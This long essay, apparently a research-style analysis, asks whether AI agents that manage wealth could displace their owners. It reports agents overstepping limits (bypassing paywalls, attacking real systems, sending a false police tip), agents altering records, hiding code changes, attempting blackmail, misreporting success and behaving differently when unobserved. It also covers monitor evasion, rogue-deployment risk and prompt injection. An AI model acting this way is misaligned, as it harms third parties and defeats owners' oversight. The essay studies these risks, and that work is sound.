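Arbel and colleagues expect two forces to shape these companies, the first of which is incentives. A manager that gives full control to an agent with different goals has no remedy in court, because the law treats whatever that agent signs as the company's own act. Suppose one copy of a model has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other compare prices for a car to the airport, and trust it with more only after seeing how it behaves.

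The second is selection among companies. Some managers will trust the wrong agents, and rival agents inside their companies will then race to spend company money on their own aims. Those companies will run out of money, be unable to buy computing power and stop operating. Over time, the surviving companies will be those whose controlling agents work toward the same aims.

This selection favors companies whose agents in charge agree with one another, whether or not they agree with the owner. A company whose agents all want to serve the owner would survive, but so might one whose agents all want it to expand forever. Owners still have some influence, since they choose the first manager and can learn which models run companies well.

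Legally, an A-corp's growth makes its owner richer. If a $100 million company earns 10% a year and the owner takes nothing out, it will have about $673 million after 20 years. All of it belongs to the owner, but agents decide day to day how to use it.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner may dislike agents spending company money on their own goals, and could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They think the owner of a successful company might instead give its agents "salaries" by letting them use some of the assets as they wish. This resembles Ines's bargain, but the agents have less protection because the owner can still empty the company.

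Selection among A-corps could also favour owners who rarely use that power. Dutta and Radner showed that a firm is more likely to survive if it pays out less. If that holds for A-corps, most of those still operating after many decades will have owners who took little money out, and agents will control the largest sums in these companies. Their owners might be extremely rich on paper but take almost no part in deciding how to use the money.

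Arbel and colleagues answer the worry that AIs would come to control much of the economy by arguing that the gains from automation must go somewhere, and that without A-corps they might go to a few AI companies. They add that humans would keep the vote and could tax A-corps or keep them out of critical industries. This is a reasonable defence of A-corps against the alternative, but it relies on voters, rather than the A-corp's design, to correct the outcome.

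### An off-switch without ownership

Even full property rights for agents might not end residual control. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon argue that rights are compatible with shutdown. In the hardest case they consider, US law recognises some future AI systems as natural persons with a right to go on existing. They think the law could still require every such system to have a reversible off-switch, which would suspend the system and store its weights and state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They don't recommend building such systems, and describe their proposal as a plan B in case somebody does.

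Alexander and Simon also question whether an agent without rights would be easier to stop. Its owner would have no paperwork to file, but the agent might resist. They compare stopping an agent with rights to detaining a cooperative suspect, and stopping one without rights to clearing a minefield in a hailstorm.

This kind of control would steer selection much less than ownership does. An owner can drop an agent for any reason, even because a competitor's agent is slightly more helpful, whereas the authorities could suspend one only for being dangerous. The agent in Salib and Goldstein's example that shares only 40% of its maker's goals could keep working and saving.

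Suspension might not stop an agent's wealth from growing. If an agent owned $100 million of shares that returned 10% a year, it would have $161 million after a five-year suspension. To limit its economic power, a court would have to freeze its assets as well.

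## Whether owners who delegate more to AI agents are outgrowing the rest

If competition favours owners who delegate, those who leave everything to an agent, like Omar, should be growing faster than those who approve every trade, like Mei. Omar's and Mei's returns were made up, and real figures are hard to find because agents that can run much of a business are very new and few companies publish how many decisions they hand over. Economists have better evidence on narrower questions, such as how reliably markets reward efficient firms.

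### How strongly markets select among firms

Friedman thought firms that failed to maximise profits would tend to lose ground. Anyone testing this has to measure each firm's efficiency, but most records show only its revenue. Suppose two concrete plants each spend $100,000 a month. One makes 1,250 tonnes and sells them at $88 each, for $110,000. The other makes 1,000 tonnes but sells them at $115 each, for $115,000, because it is the only plant near a large building site. The second plant looks better on revenue, but it makes 20% less concrete from the same spending.

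Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on each producer's quantities and prices. More efficient producers tended to charge lower prices. Efficiency and strong demand both helped producers survive, but earlier studies had understated both effects because they relied on revenue, which mixes the two. Selection among firms is therefore stronger than those studies suggested, but it acts on demand as well as efficiency. A firm with a mediocre AI agent and a good location could outlast one with an excellent agent and few customers.

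Some companies have also lasted a long time without trying to maximise their owners' profit. Foundations, which are non-profit bodies with no owners, control the large Danish companies Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. The economist Steen Thomsen and co-authors have found that foundation-owned companies tend to survive longer than others. This fits Dutta and Radner's result that firms that pay out less are more likely to survive. But founders presumably set up foundations mainly for companies that are already doing well, which would make foundation ownership look better than it is.

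Mei could take some comfort from these companies, since a market that has room for them may also have room for an owner who insists on approving trades. But survival is not enough to keep her share of total wealth, because a brewery can stay in business for 150 years while losing market share every year.

### What a better agent wins in a deal

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold things for its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 volunteers each got a $100 budget and a short interview with Claude about what they wanted to trade. Their agents then haggled over items such as a snowboard and a folding bike without consulting anyone. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

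Anthropic ran three other versions in parallel. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. People averaged 5.4 deals in the version that counted, so at that rate the better model would have been worth about $14 to someone with a $100 budget.

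The people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals by Haiku and Opus as almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Owners who can't tell that their agent is worse have no reason to replace it, so the advantage of a stronger model could last. However, the experiment was small, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive.

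If an owner's advantage comes only from the model, rivals can remove it by paying for the same model. An advantage from the owner's skill would be harder to copy, and Imas, Lee and Misra found signs of one in *Agentic Interactions*. Their participants wrote instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal, earned a bonus for reaching it, and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

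When AI agents negotiated for people, the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. Characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Better models made "not much of a difference".

This seems to contradict Anthropic's result, in which the model mattered and instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The tasks may explain the difference. Anthropic's volunteers talked to Claude for less than ten minutes, which gave them little chance to use skill, whereas the car negotiators wrote a full strategy and could improve it by trial and error.

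MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* describes a competition, held by MIT researchers, in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. It reports that across more than 180,000 negotiations, warm and friendly agents consistently did better than cold ones. But prompt injection, which means slipping commands into a message in the hope that the other agent will obey them, could also be highly effective. An owner might therefore do best with a friendly agent that also uses prompt injection.

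Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 business contract negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew what demand to expect bargained over a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The strongest models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

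But stronger models didn't reliably win their owners a bigger share of that profit. When a buyer facing the same seller switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to the weaker GPT-5-mini, its share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. Yet Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen, was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27%. The biggest influence was how patient each agent was instructed to be, which accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares. An owner can set this for free, whatever a delay would really cost, so a rival who worked out the best setting could use it too.

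*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, found that the choice of agent explained two to eight times as much variation in results as the type of opponent did. Agents that settled quickly got less. Doubao 2.0 Pro settled in about two rounds and scored 0.55 on the test's measure of surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75.

Mei needs to know how an agent compares with her, rather than with another agent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports on a trading game played by 216 people, as well as by language models and simpler statistical agents. People and language models earned similar totals, and the statistical agents earned the most. Mei would have gained little in this game by letting a language model play for her, although newer models might beat her.

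An owner who negotiates well herself might still fall behind because she can only deal with so many suppliers. Liang and Xu note that automated bargaining can reach suppliers that firms couldn't afford to negotiate with one by one. An owner whose agent gets ordinary terms from 1,000 suppliers may gain more than one who personally gets excellent terms from ten.

Platforms could reduce these bargaining advantages by having agents trade through well-designed auctions, where skill at haggling would matter less. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early evidence that agents left to bargain among themselves can reach lopsided results, and describes auctions as an established way to decide who gets what.

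### From faster work to company profits

Bargaining is a small part of running a company. Software development is a broader test because developers started delegating work to AI early and keep detailed records of what they produce.

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so the paper's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times the previous output.

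The company also delegated more of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. This is a real case of the drift Hendrycks imagined at an advertising company, although here the pressure came from the company's own target. The share of changes that developers had to reverse didn't rise. But spending on AI tools per change rose more than tenfold in nine months, and He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the extra code was worth.

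Much of the extra code that AI helps write never becomes finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool saved 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release.

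One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which is low, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose finished output depends equally on the amount of code c and the amount of human effort h, and both start at 1. Output is then (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3). With the same human effort, twice as much code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by about 26%, which is also roughly the limit for unlimited code.

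Owners would therefore gain most by also delegating the stages that humans still do. This gives them a strong reason to remove human approval once agents can do the checking, so the gap between Omar and Mei could stay small for years and then widen quickly.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. Selection could still be at work if developers who delegate are taking users from those who don't, which would not necessarily show up in total use. But a growing share of new apps reach almost nobody, which means much of the extra work is not attracting users.

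Company-wide surveys also find small effects. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. Some 37% credited AI with at least some effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large organisations using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. If agents quickly raised profits, the share of respondents crediting AI with an effect should have risen too, although the benefits may take longer to arrive.

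Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If a firm gained 1.4% on an equal-sized rival every three years, it would take about 500 years to become ten times the rival's size.

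These executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so they were judging weaker agents than those now on sale. Most were also probably not describing delegation. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was "widespread but shallow" and mostly took the form of subscriptions. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails counts as an adopter in such surveys, but it has handed over almost no decisions.

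### Companies that spend more on AI

The closest study to a comparison of Omar and Mei looks at how much firms spend on AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked payment records from 21,559 American firms to data on their workforces. The heaviest AI spenders increased their staff by roughly 10% after adopting AI, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Light spenders saw no statistically significant change.

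The owner-selection view would predict this if firms that spend more on AI also delegate more to it, but that link is uncertain. A firm could buy a lot of AI and still have people approve everything. Headcount is also a poor measure of an owner's wealth, since a fully automated company could grow enormously without hiring anyone. The payment records come from Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, so the firms may not be typical. Ramp also employs two of the three researchers.

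Fast-growing firms may also be more likely to buy AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms were especially likely to use it. At the software company, developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than their colleagues before they began using it. Unless a comparison accounts for this, differences that existed before adoption will look like effects of AI.

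*Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) covers 30 years of patents and finds that firms with AI patents also grew significantly faster than firms with other kinds. A firm's stock market value rose by $71 million on average after an AI patent. But these firms may be earning money from AI that other people use, so their growth is better evidence that selection favours owners who supply agents than that it favours owners who delegate to them. *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) finds that firms that adopted AI went on to produce more patents than firms that didn't, and that their patents were cited more often. This suggests that users benefit as well, though patents are a weak measure of wealth.

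### A head start or a higher growth rate

Even a reliable finding that heavy users of AI had grown by 10% would not settle whether selection favours them, because the gain could be one-time or continuing. Suppose two firms are the same size and one delegates more to AI agents. That firm might gain 10% once and then grow at the same rate as the other, or it might grow at 5% a year while the other grows at 3%.

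| Years | Delegating firm's share after a single 10% gain | Delegating firm's share with faster growth every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 52% |
| 25 | 52% | 62% |
| 50 | 52% | 72% |

After five years, the firms' sizes look the same in both cases. Economic selection requires the faster growth to continue, but nobody has been able to follow companies that use capable AI agents long enough to find out whether it does.

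A one-time gain seems more likely if everyone can rent the same agents. Anthropic's volunteers could have removed their disadvantage by switching from Haiku to Opus if they had known about it. Once all firms in an industry use equally good agents, competition may also force them to pass the savings on to customers.

However, a series of head starts can add up to a higher growth rate. A firm that gained 10% on its rivals every five years, because it was always first to delegate to the newest agents, would grow about two percentage points a year faster than they did. The same firm would have to lead each time, since the gains would roughly cancel out if a different one led in every round. Machine fluency could keep the same firm ahead if it carries over from one model to the next, which the car experiment didn't test.

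A convincing test would follow the same owners for ten years or more and compare the growth of those who let agents act alone with that of those who use the same agents but approve their decisions. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) offers a framework for choosing among measures of how firms use AI. The useful measure here would be the share of decisions that agents make without approval, since AI spending and the number of subscriptions could be the same in both groups.

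A test of whether owners who delegate more are outgrowing the rest would need to include firms that failed, because an agent that takes large risks can make its owner look successful until it loses everything. It would also need to track owners' total wealth, because a company's accounts don't show what its owners do with their dividends. Researchers could use tax records like Norway's for this if they could link them to records of what each owner's agents did.

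Researchers could separate the effect of delegation from the quality of the owner much as He and colleagues did for developers. Firms will stop requiring human approval at different times, so researchers could compare each firm's growth with its own earlier growth and with that of firms that still required approval. If early delegators were still gaining share years after their rivals had also delegated, selection would be favouring their owners. If the gap stopped growing once those rivals delegated, delegation would have given the early firms only a head start.

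## How closely owned agents follow their owners' wishes

An owner benefits from delegating only if the agent mostly does what the owner wants. Omar's agent secretly kept 2% of his fortune each year, but that figure was only an assumption, and real agents also fail their owners in other ways. An agent can make a mistake, such as ordering far too much stock. It can finish a task by doing things its owner would forbid. It can also pursue something its owner never asked for.

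Agents gain no wealth from mistakes or overeagerness, so selection could move from owners to agents only if agents pursued their own goals and later versions kept doing so.

### What managers cost shareholders

Owners have long tolerated human agents who don't fully follow their wishes. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder owned enough stock to control the managers. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of 1% of its stock. Berle and Means concluded that the managers of such companies could keep themselves in office and run the business for their own benefit.

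Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) estimates part of what shareholders lose when companies don't follow their wishes. Boards of large American companies dismissed only about 2% of chief executives a year. Taylor modelled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and decides whether to look for another. To match this low rate, the average board in the model has to act as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor thinks most of this reflects boards protecting executives, and estimates that companies would be worth 3% more to shareholders without that protection.

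A single 3% loss is much smaller than Omar's, because growing by 12% a year instead of 14% leaves him with 30% less after 20 years. Fraud may cost shareholders more than weak boards do. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2024) studied the frauds that came to light after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed and its former clients faced closer scrutiny. They estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year and that only a third of frauds are ever detected. They put the cost at 1.6% of shareholder value a year.

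That is close to Omar's 2%, but most of it is destroyed value rather than money that managers keep and invest. Managers also spend much of what they keep, and they eventually retire. This slack has made some managers rich, but it hasn't let them replace shareholders as the owners of large companies.

### Agents that ran shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, have let agents run several small shops. The first was in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent, a version of Claude, was instructed to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* reports that it started with $1,000 and had less than $800 after a month. When an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal,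 the agent bought a stock of cubes and sold them at a loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic put a second AI agent in charge of the shopkeeper and told it to enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite the manager. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Omar would have the same problem if he used one copy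 of a model to audit another.

Much of what the shop gave up went to its customers, Anthropic employees who enjoyed the haggling. Anthropic suspects this happened because training models to be helpful led the agent to treat customers as a friend would. A human manager who gave stock away might be rewarding friends or taking bribes, but this agent gained nothing.

Other departures came from ignorance of the law. The two agents were ready to agree to buy onions at a later date for a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered somebody a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An owner who never checked might have learned of either mistake only when it caused legal trouble. People still approved every purchase and stepped in to help the agents with awkward customers, so Anthropic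 delegated less completely than Omar does.

Customers who wanted to cheat were even more successful. Wall Street Journal reporters quickly manipulated a machine in their newsroom, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

NDTV's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs then began a larger trial in April 2026, giving an agent called Luna a corporate credit card, a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease on a San Francisco boutique with two human employees. Luna chose the stock and set the prices, but it ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). AllMind's *An AI started and employed an entire store with $100,000* adds that Luna made staffing mistakes on the opening weekend and was slow to tell job applicants that it was an AI. Early sales were only about $2,000.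 Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said that Luna could do each task separately but might lack the strategy needed to make a profit.

Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Andon's agents were running shops and cafés, hiring staff and passing labour inspections with no human decision-makers. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said he no longer thought humans could do much better. Financial accounts showing a profit would be more convincing than his opinion, since his company sells the idea.

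These shops are too small and artificial to give a figure like Taylor's 3%. Anthropic's staff were trying to make the agent fail, and in any shop it is hard to tell an agent's lack of skill from a lack of loyalty. But the money the shops lost went to customers and candle suppliers, and none of the agents is known to have kept anything for itself.

### Harm done to finish a task

Agents have also caused trouble by trying too hard. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on other people's servers, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access check, and got around limits on its own web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a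 police department a false tip about a homicide. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes another case, in which Claude took vote totals that are normally sold but did not touch any voter's records.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and notified the government agencies involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The agent gained nothing from a false tip or a free set of vote totals, but Anthropic, as its owner, briefed the White House.

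More serious cases arose in security tests, where a model has to break into a practice target and find secret data. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw similar behaviour in its own tests, which deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

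Anthropic at first treated its own incidents mainly as a configuration error, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from it. After a closer look, Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with stronger hints that the systems were real, it admitted more often that it might do harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous.

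An agent can do the job it was given and still cause damage that its owner may have to answer for. But not every owner would object. Anthropic mentions a business test in which Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. If the owner would have approved, there is no principal-agent slack, and the harm falls on other people, as in Hendrycks's example of the law-breaking company.

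Overeager agents could also mislead their owners. Suppose Omar pays thousands of dollars for experiments in which an agent looks for a better way to forecast prices. The agent finds only a small improvement, but its report calls the work a success. Omar would find it hard to tell whether the agent made a mistake or was overeager, since a model that learns from praise for successful work could learn to make its work look successful. Either way, if he reads only the report, he will pay for more research than the results justify.

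### Ends of an agent's own

Agents sometimes act on motives nobody gave them. Anthropic has published case studies in which models worked against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. They altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. In earlier experiments, some leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage in invented situations. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

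These cases show that models can have such motives, but not how often they do in ordinary use. None of the motives was wealth. The methods are more worrying than the motives, because an agent that can hide a code change from its user might also be able to hide a payment.

The closest thing to a rate of departures from owners' wishes comes from Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that the monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses and attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01%. If Omar's agent produced 1,000 responses a day, he could expect at most about one clearly dishonest response every 16 months and about 36 attempts to get around a restriction each year. These rates are low, but a single dishonest response could move a lot of money, and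 the rates include only the cases that the monitoring detected.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts after the security incidents and found no others as severe as the four it assessed. In those four, it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to avoid oversight. This is good evidence that the attacks came from overeagerness. The search is weaker evidence about diversion, because it looked for models reaching the internet and would have missed an agent that quietly padded its owner's computing bill.

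METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, is less reassuring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This was a judgement about what the agents could have done, not a report that any had done it. Still, agents running in secret would be a first step towards the population of self-supporting agents that Millidge wants to prevent.

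In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour without the company knowing. It also lists reasons this could be wrong, including that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

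METR replied in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and only secondarily because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but the reviewers say that they removed nothing and changed none of their conclusions.

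If an agent is safe only because it isn't capable enough to cheat, its owner can't assume that a more capable successor will be safe too. Owners still want more capable agents because those agents earn more.

### What carries over to later versions

The evidence on whether bad behaviour passes from one version of a model to the next is mixed. When Anthropic rebuilt the worst security incident as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Biased reasoning has also generally declined from one released model to the next, and Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training caused the decline.

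This is what Boudry and Friederich would expect, since the developers saw a trait they disliked and partly removed it. But they saw it only after the damage, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might behave better or worse on real systems than the 30% figure suggests.

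Breeding also removes only what developers can detect. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An agent that changes its answers depending on who will see them would be hard to audit.

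The tendency to please customers was the trait that most clearly carried over between the shop agents. The first shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its successors on Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and customers could still talk all of them into bad deals. Developers have little reason to remove this trait completely, because it makes models pleasant to use. Such an agent might even become more widely used while costing some of its owners money, like Lewontin's fungus particle, which multiplies at its host's expense. But the money goes to customers, so the agents' share of wealth stays at zero.

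Overeagerness could resemble ambition in an agent whose task never ends. In the worst security incident, Mythos 5 looked for money to buy something it needed for its task. In a test, that search ends when the run does. An agent that Omar had told to make as much money as possible could go on acquiring resources for decades, and to an observer it would look just like an agent that wanted to be rich.

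If Omar told the agent to stop or took the money out, a merely overeager agent should accept this, whereas one with ends of its own would have a reason to resist or pretend to comply. So far, models' reactions mostly point to overeagerness. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company far less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission, and in some of the incidents the models tried to abandon the task. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, although in most reruns it carried on. But none of these models would have lost money of its own by stopping, as an agent with a hidden fund would.

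## Whether economic importance brings pressure for AI rights

Agents that want nothing for themselves won't ask for wages, but their owners might still decide to give them rights. In nineteenth-century Britain and America, husbands legally controlled most of what their wives earned. Men held nearly all the votes, yet they changed the law. Some economists think they did so because they stood to gain from giving up some of their control. If the owners of AI agents also saw a gain in giving up some control, agents might not remain property once they did much of the work.

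### Why husbands gave up property

Under coverture, a doctrine of English and American law, a wife's wages and movable goods went to her husband. In *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights*, Rick Geddes and Dean Lueck (2002) treat this as an incentive problem. A wife who can't keep her earnings has little reason to train for better work, and her husband can't watch her at work.

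Suppose a wife would earn $100 if her husband took everything and $160 if she kept half. The husband prefers to take everything, because half of $160 is only $80. If schooling and city jobs raise the $160 to $240, he does better by letting her keep half, since his share is now $120. Geddes and Lueck found that American states tended to grant married women rights to their own property and earnings earlier where people were richer, more girls went to school and cities were larger.

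Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?*, model why men would vote to give women rights. In their model, each man wants his own wife to have no rights, but he wants other men's wives to have them because his daughters will marry other men and because mothers with more say at home invest more in their children's education. As education becomes more valuable, men vote to give all wives rights, though no man would have given them only to his own wife.

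Some early laws giving wives property rights had other motives. Mississippi, which had few cities, passed one of the first in 1839. Much of it dealt with the slaves a wife owned, and it kept her husband's creditors from seizing them, so such laws could be useful to husbands in debt.

Owners of AI agents have a divided interest like the one Doepke and Tertilt describe. Omar wants complete control of his own agent, but he wants other people's agents to keep their promises and to have money that a court can seize. He might therefore vote for a law that lets agents make binding contracts and hold funds. The law's purpose would be to protect people who deal with agents, and it wouldn't necessarily make the agents richer.

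### Paying for work that nobody can watch

Economists have also asked why some slaveholders let slaves keep money. Yoram Barzel's *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (1977) explains this by the cost of supervision. An owner who takes everything a slave produces has to pay somebody to supervise, because the slave gains nothing by working well. The owner can instead demand a fixed amount and let the slave keep the rest.

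Suppose a potter makes goods worth 1,000 coins a year under an overseer who costs 300, which leaves the owner 700. If the owner instead demands 800 and lets the potter keep anything above that, the potter might make 1,100. The owner is then 100 better off, and the potter can save 300 a year, enough to buy freedom in five years at a price of 1,500. The bargain depends on overseers being expensive. If one cost only 100, the owner would get 900 by keeping the overseer and would have no reason to offer these terms.

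Stefano Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, asks which kinds of work lead to such bargains. Threats can force people to work hard at simple tasks, such as cutting cane in a gang, where an overseer sees at once who has slowed down. They work much less well when a task needs care, because frightened people make mistakes and resentful ones can do damage that nobody notices until later. The model therefore predicts that owners will use force on field workers but offer craftsmen and managers rewards and a prospect of freedom.

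Most of what AI agents do is careful work of this sort, such as writing software or running a shop. If agents were like people, the model would predict that owners offer them a share.

### The slave's fund in Rome

Roman owners could let a slave run a workshop, a shop or a bank with a fund called the peculium, which might include cash, goods and even other slaves. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius who worked in the treasury for Gaul, had at least sixteen slaves of his own. They put up a memorial to him.

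The whole fund, called the peculium, legally belonged to the master, who could take it back at any time. A slave who used it to buy freedom was paying the master with the master's own money, so the bargain depended on the master's word and on custom.

The law developed mainly for the people who traded with slaves. If a slave's business failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the master, but normally only up to the value of the fund. This gave masters something close to limited liability, unless they had appointed the slave to manage the business, which made them liable for all its debts.

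Roman law did change slightly in the slaves' favour. In the 160s, the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus ruled that slaves who had found the money for somebody to buy them could complain to an official if the buyer then refused to free them. But slaves ran a good deal of Roman business for centuries without gaining a right to own the fund.

The peculium also covered sons, who could own nothing while their fathers were alive. Augustus let sons serving as soldiers leave their army earnings to whomever they chose. Slaves who ran shops were economically important too, but an emperor had more reason to fear discontent in the army.

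### Slave soldiers who took over a state

The rulers of medieval Egypt bought boys, mostly from the Turkic peoples north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry called Mamluks, meaning "owned". The sultan al-Salih Ayyub relied on them heavily. After he died in 1249, during a war against French crusaders, his heir, Turanshah, began promoting his own followers over his father's Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks killed him, and they and their successors ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

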